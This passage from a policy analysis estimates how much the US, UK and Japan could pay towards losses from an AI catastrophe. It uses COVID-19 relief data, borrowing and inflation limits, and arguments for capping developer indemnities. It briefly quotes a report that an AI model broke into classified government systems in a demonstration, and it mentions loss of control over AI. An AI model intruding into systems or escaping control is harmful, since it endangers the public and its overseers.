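None of the three rates is precise. The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value close to the Department of Transportation's, but tells its analysts to test values from about half to one and a half times that amount. Across that range, the loss from one million deaths would be roughly $7 trillion to $20 trillion. The September 11 average reflects the salaries of Manhattan finance workers, and Congress created the fund partly to keep families from suing the airlines. A virus that mainly killed retired people would lead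 to much smaller awards for lost earnings. In England and Wales, the family of a pensioner with no dependants might receive little more than funeral costs and a fixed bereavement payment, which has been £15,120 since 2020.

The bottom left-hand figure, $137 trillion, is more than four times what the United States produces in a year, and it applies the method beyond the small risks it suits. The method relies on what people will pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, but they don't have the money to pay 10,000 times as much to avoid certain death. A society facing the loss of 3% of its members might also care about more than the sum of the individual risks, such as whether its hospitals and food supply would keep working. The figure is reasonable as a sign that prevention would be worth an enormous amount, but not as an estimate of what anyone would be charged.

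Injuries could add a lot to all of these sums. The September 11 fund made almost as many awards for injuries as for deaths, and the injury awards averaged around $400,000. A pandemic can leave many more people ill for years than it kills, and a lifetime of care for one badly injured person can cost more than the award for a death.

### COVID-19 as a yardstick

COVID-19 is the one recent catastrophe for which economists have tried to add up all three kinds of loss. In October 2020, the Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that it would cost the United States $16 trillion, the figure Friedman cites. They assumed that the country would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021. They based lost output on official budget forecasts for the following decade and valued an expected 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, a deliberately cautious figure. They then added the losses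 from long-term illness among survivors and from a rise in anxiety and depression.

Congress provided $4.65 trillion of COVID-19 relief, which is 29% of the $16.1 trillion loss. The share is 28% if one counts only the money that agencies had paid out by March 2025.

Deaths and the economy turned out very differently from the forecast. GAO reports that deaths peaked at about 26,000 a week in January 2021, three months after the estimate appeared, and that the annual death rate was higher in 2021 than in 2020. By the end of 2024, death certificates listed COVID-19 for about 1.2 million people, almost twice what Cutler and Summers had assumed. In 2022 Cutler raised the estimated cost of long-term illness to $3.7 trillion.

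The economy, by contrast, recovered much faster than official forecasters had expected. American output fell by about 2% in 2020, when it would normally have grown by about 2%, a loss of roughly $0.9 trillion. Output then grew by about 6% in 2021, which took it almost back to its earlier path. On this simple comparison, the country lost about $1 trillion of output in total, compared with the $7.6 trillion forecast.

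| | Cutler and Summers, 2020 ($ trillion) | With later data ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | about 1 |
| Deaths, at $7 million each | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Long-term illness | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Anxiety and depression | 1.6 | 1.6 (no later figure) |
| Total | 16.1 | 14.7 |

The totals are similar only because two large errors happened to cancel. With the later data, the government paid 32% of the loss. Valuing each death at $11.6 million, the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020, raises the total loss to about $20 trillion and lowers the share paid to 23%.

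Other economists have put the lost output much higher. Jakub Hlávka and Adam Rose of the University of Southern California estimated in 2023 that it would reach $14 trillion by the end of that year, before counting any value for lives. They used a model of the whole economy to compare the outcome with a world without the pandemic. Their figure is hard to reconcile with how quickly output returned to its previous path, unless the economy would otherwise have grown far faster than it had in the 2010s. The simple comparison also has a weakness. The $1 trillion is what the country lost after its government had spent $4.65 trillion, partly to prevent a larger loss, and output would have fallen further if that relief had not supported spending and jobs.

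Relief equalled about 30% of the losses, but it was not distributed in proportion to what each victim lost. In hindsight, the relief was more than four times the lost output, and many households received cheques without having lost any income. The government paid almost nothing for the deaths, which were the largest loss.

The main exception was that the Federal Emergency Management Agency reimbursed families up to $9,000 per funeral. It paid a little over $3 billion for around half a million deaths, an average of about $6,500. The total was 0.07% of the relief money, and the average was less than a thousandth of the $7 million at which Cutler and Summers valued a life.

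An indemnity would reverse this pattern. A court would award most of the money to injured people and bereaved families, and little or nothing to a restaurant that lost customers because people stayed at home. Although the 29% fairly measures how much the American government raised relative to the size of a disaster, it doesn't reliably indicate what share of their losses the victims of an AI catastrophe would get back.

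### Losses that no government could pay

A payout can only transfer goods and services from people who still have them to people who have lost theirs. A larger disaster creates more claims and leaves less to meet them with. If an attack halved a country's output for a year, its government would have half the usual tax base, and lenders would doubt that the remaining half was safe. A state that had lost its tax records, its payments system or control of its territory might legally owe compensation but be unable to deliver it. Nobody knows how large a disaster would have to be to leave a government unable to compensate victims, but no rich country has come near that point since the Second World War.

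In the most extreme case, an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, leaving nobody to pay or receive compensation. The lives of about 340 million Americans, at $13.7 million each, come to $4.7 quadrillion, or about 146 years of US GDP. That is far more than any fund, tax or loan could provide.

This is why Trout calls governments judgment-proof against existential risks. One of his arguments for charging developers a fee is that it reduces what a disaster would cost the state, but he accepts that this argument fails when the state would not survive to pay. The fee could then help only by preventing disasters, either by making dangerous projects more expensive or by funding safety research. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $4.7 quadrillion would justify a fee of $4.7 billion, while a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify a fee of $4.7 trillion. Experts have no record of past events that would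 let them tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

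## How much of those losses could a government cover?

A government could pay something towards almost any loss short of extinction. One rough way to estimate the amount is to start with what the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan paid during the pandemic, then adjust for how an AI catastrophe would differ. Several steps depend on assumptions that nobody can test in advance, and changing one of them can halve or double the estimate.

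### From pandemic relief to compensation

The American government paid out 22% of a year's GDP in pandemic relief, the British government 18% and the Japanese government 15%. The same shares of 2026 GDP are about $7 trillion, $760 billion (£570 billion) and $660 billion. British GDP is taken to be about £3.2 trillion, because the OBR expects revenue of £1,316 billion in 2026–27, or 41.4% of national income. All three governments made most of their payments within about three years, so the estimate uses the same period.

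This money would have to cover both compensation and ordinary emergency relief, such as unemployment benefits and hospital funding. In the American pandemic response, unemployment insurance, the health emergency fund and food assistance made up 24% of what agencies paid. Adding the small-business programmes brings the share to 43%, and adding the funds for state and local governments brings it to 54%.

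The estimate assumes that relief would take 40% in all three countries. That leaves 13.2% of GDP for compensation in the United States, 10.8% in the United Kingdom and 9% in Japan. Relief might take less because the two overlap. For example, someone whose compensation covers lost wages does not also need unemployment benefit.

### How an AI catastrophe would differ

In 2020, relief mostly replaced spending that had stopped. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Inflation* (Kliesen and Wheelock, 2023) reports that American inflation fell from 1.8% in January 2020 to 0.4% in May, even as federal transfer payments were rising from about 14% of GDP to an average of 22% over the following year. Shops and factories could supply more once they reopened. An attack that destroyed power stations, data or payment systems would leave less to buy, so the same relief payments would raise prices more.

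Suppose people spend $100 on 100 loaves of bread, and the government gives them another $5, which they also spend on bread. If bakeries have idle ovens and bake three more loaves, the price rises by about 2%. If a power cut instead limits the bakeries to 95 loaves, the price rises by about 5% without the extra $5 and by about 10.5% with it, so the $5 adds more than 5 percentage points.

Hazell and Hobler measured their inflation multiplier of 0.19 in an economy that still had unemployed workers. The estimate assumes a multiplier of 0.3 after an attack on infrastructure. It also assumes that a government would accept a 2.5% rise in prices, the effect Hazell and Hobler attribute to the relief laws of December 2020 and March 2021. The government could then pay out up to 8% of GDP, compared with 13% if the multiplier were 0.19. A pandemic started with AI's help would leave machines and buildings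 intact, so the lower multiplier might still apply.

Tax revenue could also stay low for longer than it did in the pandemic. American output was almost back on its earlier path by the end of 2021. The estimate assumes that output would stay low for two years longer after an AI catastrophe, at 5% below its earlier path. Revenue is about 30% of GDP in the United States, including state and local taxes, 41% in the United Kingdom and about 37% in Japan. If revenue fell in line with output, each country would lose between 3% and just over 4% of a year's GDP over those two years, and would have to borrow that much to maintain its existing spending.

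A collapse of the AI industry could cause a loss of this kind even if the physical damage was small. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that investment in AI added more than a percentage point to American growth in 2025, and that the top AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500 share index's returns since ChatGPT's launch. If those share prices crashed, the government would also collect less tax on capital gains.

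Debt and interest rates would start higher than in 2020. By Kliesen and Wheelock's figures, federal debt held by the public was 79% of GDP in 2019, and it is now 101%. If lenders would stop lending when debt reached 200% of GDP, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's limit, the room to borrow has shrunk by 18% since 2019. It has shrunk far more if the limit is how much interest a government can afford, because rates are several times higher. The estimate assumes that the room to borrow has shrunk by one-fifth, which may be too little, although faster growth in prices and incomes offsets part of the higher interest cost.

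ICAEW, the accountants' body for England and Wales, says "ultra-low borrowing costs" gave Britain the room to spend as it did in 2020. Borrowing costs have since risen. *IMF Data Show U.S. and France Face Fiscal Strain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the average ten-year borrowing rate of the G7 countries was more than a percentage point above its February level. Japan's ten-year yield was close to zero when the country borrowed for the pandemic. By late November 2026 it was about 2.6%, even after falling from its October peak, according to *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag* (Gehrke, 2026).

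Governments are also already using some of their capacity. The head of the IMF's fiscal department told Xinhua that subsidies and tax cuts to hold down oil prices have so far cost governments about 0.5% of GDP on average. The IMF expects American governments at all levels to borrow 8.5% of GDP in 2026, compared with 5.8% before the pandemic (李 (2026), in *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫*).

An AI catastrophe might disable the systems a government needs to make payments. The American household cheques of 2020 needed tax records, government computers and working banks. Trout and colleagues quote the head of the National Security Agency as telling senators that, in a demonstration, Claude Mythos Preview "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This makes an attack on government payments easier to imagine, though the demonstration was not an attack on the Treasury. Such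 an attack could reduce payments to almost nothing for weeks or months. The estimate includes no deduction for this delay because it would not reduce the total a government could eventually pay.

Borrowing could be easier after a disaster confined to one country than it was in 2020, when every government was borrowing at once. Investors elsewhere would have money to lend, if they still trusted that country to repay. The estimate doesn't include this possibility either, because an attack through widely used software could easily affect many countries.

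| Step | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the pandemic (% of one year's GDP) | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| After other emergency relief (assumed to take 40%) | 13.2 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| After lost tax revenue (assumed: output 5% lower for two extra years) | 10.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| After higher debt and interest (assumed to take one-fifth) | 8.2 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Inflation limit (assumed: a 2.5% price rise and a multiplier of 0.3) | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
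| Available for compensation | $2.6 trillion | $220 billion | $190 billion |

A government can pay only up to the lower of its borrowing limit and its inflation limit. The two limits are almost equal in the United States, while the borrowing limit is lower in the United Kingdom and Japan. The table applies an American multiplier to all three countries. Japan's multiplier is probably lower, which would raise its inflation limit but not the amount it could pay, because its borrowing limit would still be lower.

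### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one part of the American estimate at a time. All figures are percentages of GDP.

| Change | Borrowing limit | Inflation limit | Payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Relief takes 55% of the pandemic share, not 40% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Output is 10% lower for the two extra years, not 5% | 5.8 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Debt and interest take two-fifths, not one-fifth | 6.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
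| The inflation multiplier is 0.6, not 0.3 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The government can borrow twice as much as in the pandemic and accepts twice the price rise | 25.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Doubling the multiplier halves the payout. The changes to relief, tax revenue and interest each reduce it by a quarter to a third. Relaxing only one limit raises the payout only a little, because the government soon reaches the other. If the multiplier stayed at 0.19, for example, the United States could still pay only 8.2% of GDP, because it would reach its borrowing limit first.

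The largest difference comes from the last row, which drops the assumption that governments spent about as much as they could in 2020 and 2021. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption.

### Why the pandemic may understate capacity

None of the three governments lost access to borrowing. They stopped adding pandemic spending when legislators thought they had provided enough, so the amount they spent is a lower bound on what they could have raised in the conditions of 2020.

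The US government borrowed much more relative to GDP during World War II than during the pandemic. Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Surplus or Deficit [-] as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* puts the federal deficit at 13.9% of GDP in 1942, 29.6% in 1943, 22.2% in 1944 and 21.0% in 1945, compared with 14.5% in 2020 and 12.0% in 2021. The yearly percentages add up to 87% for the four war years and 27% for the two pandemic years.

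British borrowing peaked at 27% of GDP in 1941–42, according to the OBR's *300 years of UK public finance data*. In 1944–45 the government spent 62% of GDP and collected 39% in tax, leaving a gap of 23% of GDP. Some historians put the wartime deficits higher, at about a third of national income in both 1943 and 1944. The pandemic deficit of 2020–21 was the largest since 1946, at 14.5% of GDP by official statisticians' first estimate (The London Economic (2021)).

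These governments could borrow so much partly because they controlled what people could buy. American price controls lasted from April 1942 to June 1946, and the Federal Reserve held down interest rates on government debt. Kliesen and Wheelock put average inflation at 14.5% between July 1946 and December 1947, after the controls had ended. A modern government could ration goods after a disaster, but keeping controls in place for years would probably be harder without a war.

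Hall and Sargent (2022) calculate in *Three world wars* that lenders also lost money, after inflation, on federal bonds over the 12 years from the start of each world war. They expect the government to find it harder to impose such losses today because the bond market has changed. Foreign investors held less than 1% of federal debt at the end of 1945 and 26% at the end of 2021, and they can move their money elsewhere more easily than an American household could in 1943.

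War spending also went largely on things the country was producing more of. American output rose rapidly during the war as unemployed people found work and factories ran longer hours. A government paying compensation after losing its power stations could not rely on such growth. Japan's wartime borrowing is also a warning. Its industry was in ruins by 1945, and inflation then wiped out most of what its bondholders had lent. The wartime record is good evidence that lenders will finance more than 22% of GDP, but weaker evidence that a damaged economy could absorb the spending.

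A government could also raise taxes. Hall and Sargent find that American taxes rose somewhat in both world wars but hardly at all, relative to GDP, during the pandemic. The United States paid for the Korean War mainly by raising taxes, because President Truman disliked deficits. A permanent tax increase worth 2% of GDP would cover the interest, at 5.5%, on new debt worth 36% of GDP. Congress could probably pass such an increase more easily after a catastrophe than before one, though the people paying it might have suffered losses themselves.

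AI could also make the debt easier to carry by raising growth. Suppose the United States borrows 22% of GDP at 5.5% and keeps borrowing to pay the interest. If GDP in dollars grows by 3.8% a year, the debt from the payout will be 30% of GDP after twenty years. If AI raises growth to 6%, the debt will be 20% of GDP. But faster growth may also raise interest rates, and the growth is most likely to disappear in a catastrophe, because people might stop using AI or regulators might shut it down. The IMF's October 2026 outlook lists a fall in the price of AI-related assets and a cyberattack that threatens the financial system among its main risks, and one could cause the other.

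The unused taxes and the wartime record are the strongest of these arguments. They make the American estimate of 8% of GDP more likely to be too low than too high for a disaster that leaves most industry working. The case for raising the estimate is much weaker if the disaster destroys a large part of the country's capacity to produce.

### Paying over decades

A government does not have to pay all compensation at once. Britain's debt was 249% of GDP after the Second World War and fell to 24% by 1991–92, mostly because the economy grew and prices rose. The Office for Budget Responsibility says that British debt since 1900 has jumped in major shocks, then stayed level or gradually fallen for long periods.

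Suppose American victims have valid claims worth $10 trillion, or 31% of GDP. The Treasury could borrow the whole sum and repay it over 30 years, or pay the victims in 30 equal yearly instalments. The 30-year Treasury yield passed 5.61% on 29 September 2026 (The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026)) and was slightly lower in November. The example uses an interest rate of 5.5% and assumes, generously, that borrowing $10 trillion would not raise it.

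| | $10 trillion at once | $10 trillion over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Victims receive in the first year | $10 trillion | $333 billion |
| Treasury pays each year | $688 billion | $333 billion |
| Treasury pays in total | $20.6 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Value to victims today | $10 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| Rise in prices over two years, with a multiplier of 0.3 | 9% | 0.6% |

The flat instalments cost the Treasury half as much because they are worth half as much to the victims, who in effect replace the bondholders as lenders but receive no interest. At an interest rate of 5.5%, a dollar paid in 2056 is worth only about 20 cents today. If the instalments rose by 2% a year to keep up with prices, they would be worth $6.1 trillion. To give victims the full value of their claims in equal instalments, the government would have to pay $688 billion a year, the same as if it had borrowed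 the money.

Spreading the payments still has advantages. The Treasury does not have to sell $10 trillion of bonds in a damaged market, and victims add less to demand while goods are scarce. The first instalment would equal 1% of GDP, and the last about a third of 1% if GDP in dollars grew by 3.8% a year. Many losses also arise gradually. An injured person needs care every year, and a family loses a parent's earnings month by month. A pension suits these losses at least as well as a lump sum, but it is much less suitable for a business that has to rebuild a factory.

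Paying in instalments does not let a country use goods it has not yet produced. *The Economic Costs of Containing a Pandemic* (2020) applies an argument that the economist Paul Samuelson made about war. Soldiers need weapons during the war, so people alive at the time have to give up the labour and materials to make them, even if the government borrows the money. Replacement transformers and hospital care would likewise have to come from what the country could produce or import soon after the disaster. The argument applies less to compensation for a death, because that money does not have to pay for any particular repair.

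Investors would probably treat the promised instalments as debt. A government that owed victims $333 billion a year until 2056 could therefore borrow less for other purposes, even if its official debt ratio excluded the instalments.

### Three catastrophes

The next table compares claims of $50 billion, $3 trillion and 1.25 times annual GDP. It assumes that all the victims live in the paying country and have a valid legal claim to the full amount. At the lower end of each range, the government can spend only what the cautious estimate leaves for compensation. At the upper end, it can spend as large a share of GDP on compensation as it spent on the whole pandemic response, and finds the money for other relief elsewhere.

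The price column uses the multiplier of 0.3. The interest column assumes the government borrows everything it pays, at 5.5% in the United States and the United Kingdom and 4% in Japan. 第一财经's *日本30年期国债收益率上升4.5个基点* (2026) puts Japan's 30-year yield at 3.995% on 3 December.

| Claims | Country | Share payable (%) | Added to prices over two years (%) | Added yearly interest ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
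| $50 billion | United States | 100 | under 0.1 | 3 |
| $50 billion | United Kingdom | 100 | 0.4 | 3 |
| $50 billion | Japan | 100 | 0.3 | 2 |
| $3 trillion | United States | 87–100 | 2.4–2.8 | 140–165 |
| $3 trillion | United Kingdom | 7–25 | 1.6–5.4 | 12–42 |
| $3 trillion | Japan | 6–22 | 1.3–4.5 | 7–26 |
| $40 trillion (125% of GDP) | United States | 7–18 | 2.4–6.6 | 140–390 |
| $5.3 trillion (125% of GDP) | United Kingdom | 4–14 | 1.6–5.4 | 12–42 |
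| $5.5 trillion (125% of GDP) | Japan | 3–12 | 1.3–4.5 | 7–26 |

All three governments could easily pay for the $50 billion loss. It is less than half the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and its effect on prices would be hard to detect in the United States. The United States could also pay for most or all of the $3 trillion loss, though this would raise its yearly interest payments by up to a sixth. The United Kingdom and Japan could pay for a quarter of it at most.

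The last three rows are probably too optimistic. They are based on output being only 5% lower for two extra years, but a disaster with losses above a year's GDP would probably do more damage than that and raise the multiplier well above 0.3. The interest and price figures look modest only because the government leaves more than four-fifths of the claims unpaid.

### What size of promise a state could keep

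By the cautious estimate, the United States could honour an indemnity capped at about $2.5 trillion, and the United Kingdom and Japan could each honour one capped at about $200 billion. If conditions were as good as in 2020, and each government could still pay for relief separately, the limits would be closer to $7 trillion, $760 billion and $660 billion, respectively. The lower figures are the safer basis for a law, because victims will need the money when conditions are bad and a second disaster could follow before the government had recovered from the first.

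Even the lower American figure is almost 200 times the $13 billion that nuclear operators would contribute after a reactor accident. The United States already caps its federal terrorism insurance programme, which pays nothing towards losses above $100 billion in a year.

A cap can cover more deaths if each award is smaller. At the average September 11 award for a death, $2.5 trillion would compensate the families of about 700,000 people, and $200 billion those of about 57,000. At the vaccine programme's rate of $250,000, the same sums would cover 10 million and 800,000 deaths. To cover a severe pandemic, a British or Japanese government would have to set awards near the lower rate or pay over decades.

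The right cap will also change. If American debt reaches 120% of GDP in 2036, as the Congressional Budget Office projects, the room below 200% will be about a fifth smaller than it is now. Trout recommends that an indemnity law expire on a set date or shift more responsibility to private companies over time. An expiry date would give legislators regular chances to reconsider the cap.

A small state's promise to cover losses is worth less than a large state's, even if both manage their budgets equally well, because the damage an AI model can do does not depend on the size of the country that indemnifies its developer. A $500 billion loss is under 2% of GDP in the United States, 12% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the Netherlands. If the Dutch government could pay the same 5% of GDP as the British government, it could cover about $70 billion. A small country is also more likely to have most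 of its tax base inside the affected area.

Lenders also treat states differently. According to the IMF, large economies with debt above 100% of GDP typically have deep bond markets, where investors can easily trade large amounts, and it considers their fiscal risk moderate. Many poorer countries have more difficulty at much lower debt levels. If a developer moved to a small or poor state in return for a generous indemnity, its potential victims would therefore have little protection. Several small states could offer more protection by pooling their guarantees, as long as the same disaster didn't hit all of them.

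### Why an unlimited promise would fail

If claims reached $40 trillion, the US government could not pay them in full with money that kept its value. It could amend the law, delay payment for decades or let inflation shrink the awards. Investors and insurers know this, so they have little reason to value an unlimited promise at more than the government could pay. A government can therefore be judgment-proof at losses far smaller than those of an existential disaster.

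Germany after the First World War is an extreme example of a state that investors thought could not meet its obligations. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation* (2024) describes the reparations under the peace treaty as "large and uncertain". In June 1922 France insisted on the original payment schedule instead of a reduced one, and that summer people began to expect much higher inflation. When French troops later occupied part of Germany, the government paid for passive resistance by selling treasury bills to its central bank, which raised inflation further.

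The parallel is loose. Germany owed the money to foreign governments, had lost a war and had already financed much of its spending through its central bank. The US government would owe most awards to its own citizens, in dollars it can create. But an unlimited indemnity would also be a large obligation of unknown size, and investors who feared the total could react before the government had paid many claims.

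A cap gives investors a maximum to plan for. It also lets legislators decide in advance who gets paid first if there isn't enough money for everyone. They could rank medical care and bereaved families above damaged property. Without such a ranking, early claimants might be paid in full before people whose illnesses appeared later had filed.

A capped government promise can cover most smaller disasters, which are much more likely than large ones, even if it fails in the disasters that make people want a government backstop. In Lloyd's scenarios for an attack on payments, the least severe version accounts for 84% of the total probability. Scaled to each country, it would cost about 2.5% of GDP in the United States, 2% in the United Kingdom and 3% in Japan. Even the cautious estimate of what a government could pay is higher than each of these figures, and courts would not award damages for much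 of the lost output.

The reply is right about the number of events but less persuasive about the amount of harm. In Lloyd's figures, the least severe version of the attack accounts for only about half of the expected loss, because the rarer versions are much more expensive. Those figures also leave out engineered pandemics and loss of control over an AI system, for which nobody has reliable probabilities.

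For losses above the cap, the state has to rely on prevention. Trout and colleagues point out that a government that commits to a backstop in advance can attach conditions, such as stronger security, disclosure of information or regular contributions from developers. It could not impose them in time if it offered help only after a disaster, as governments did in 2020.
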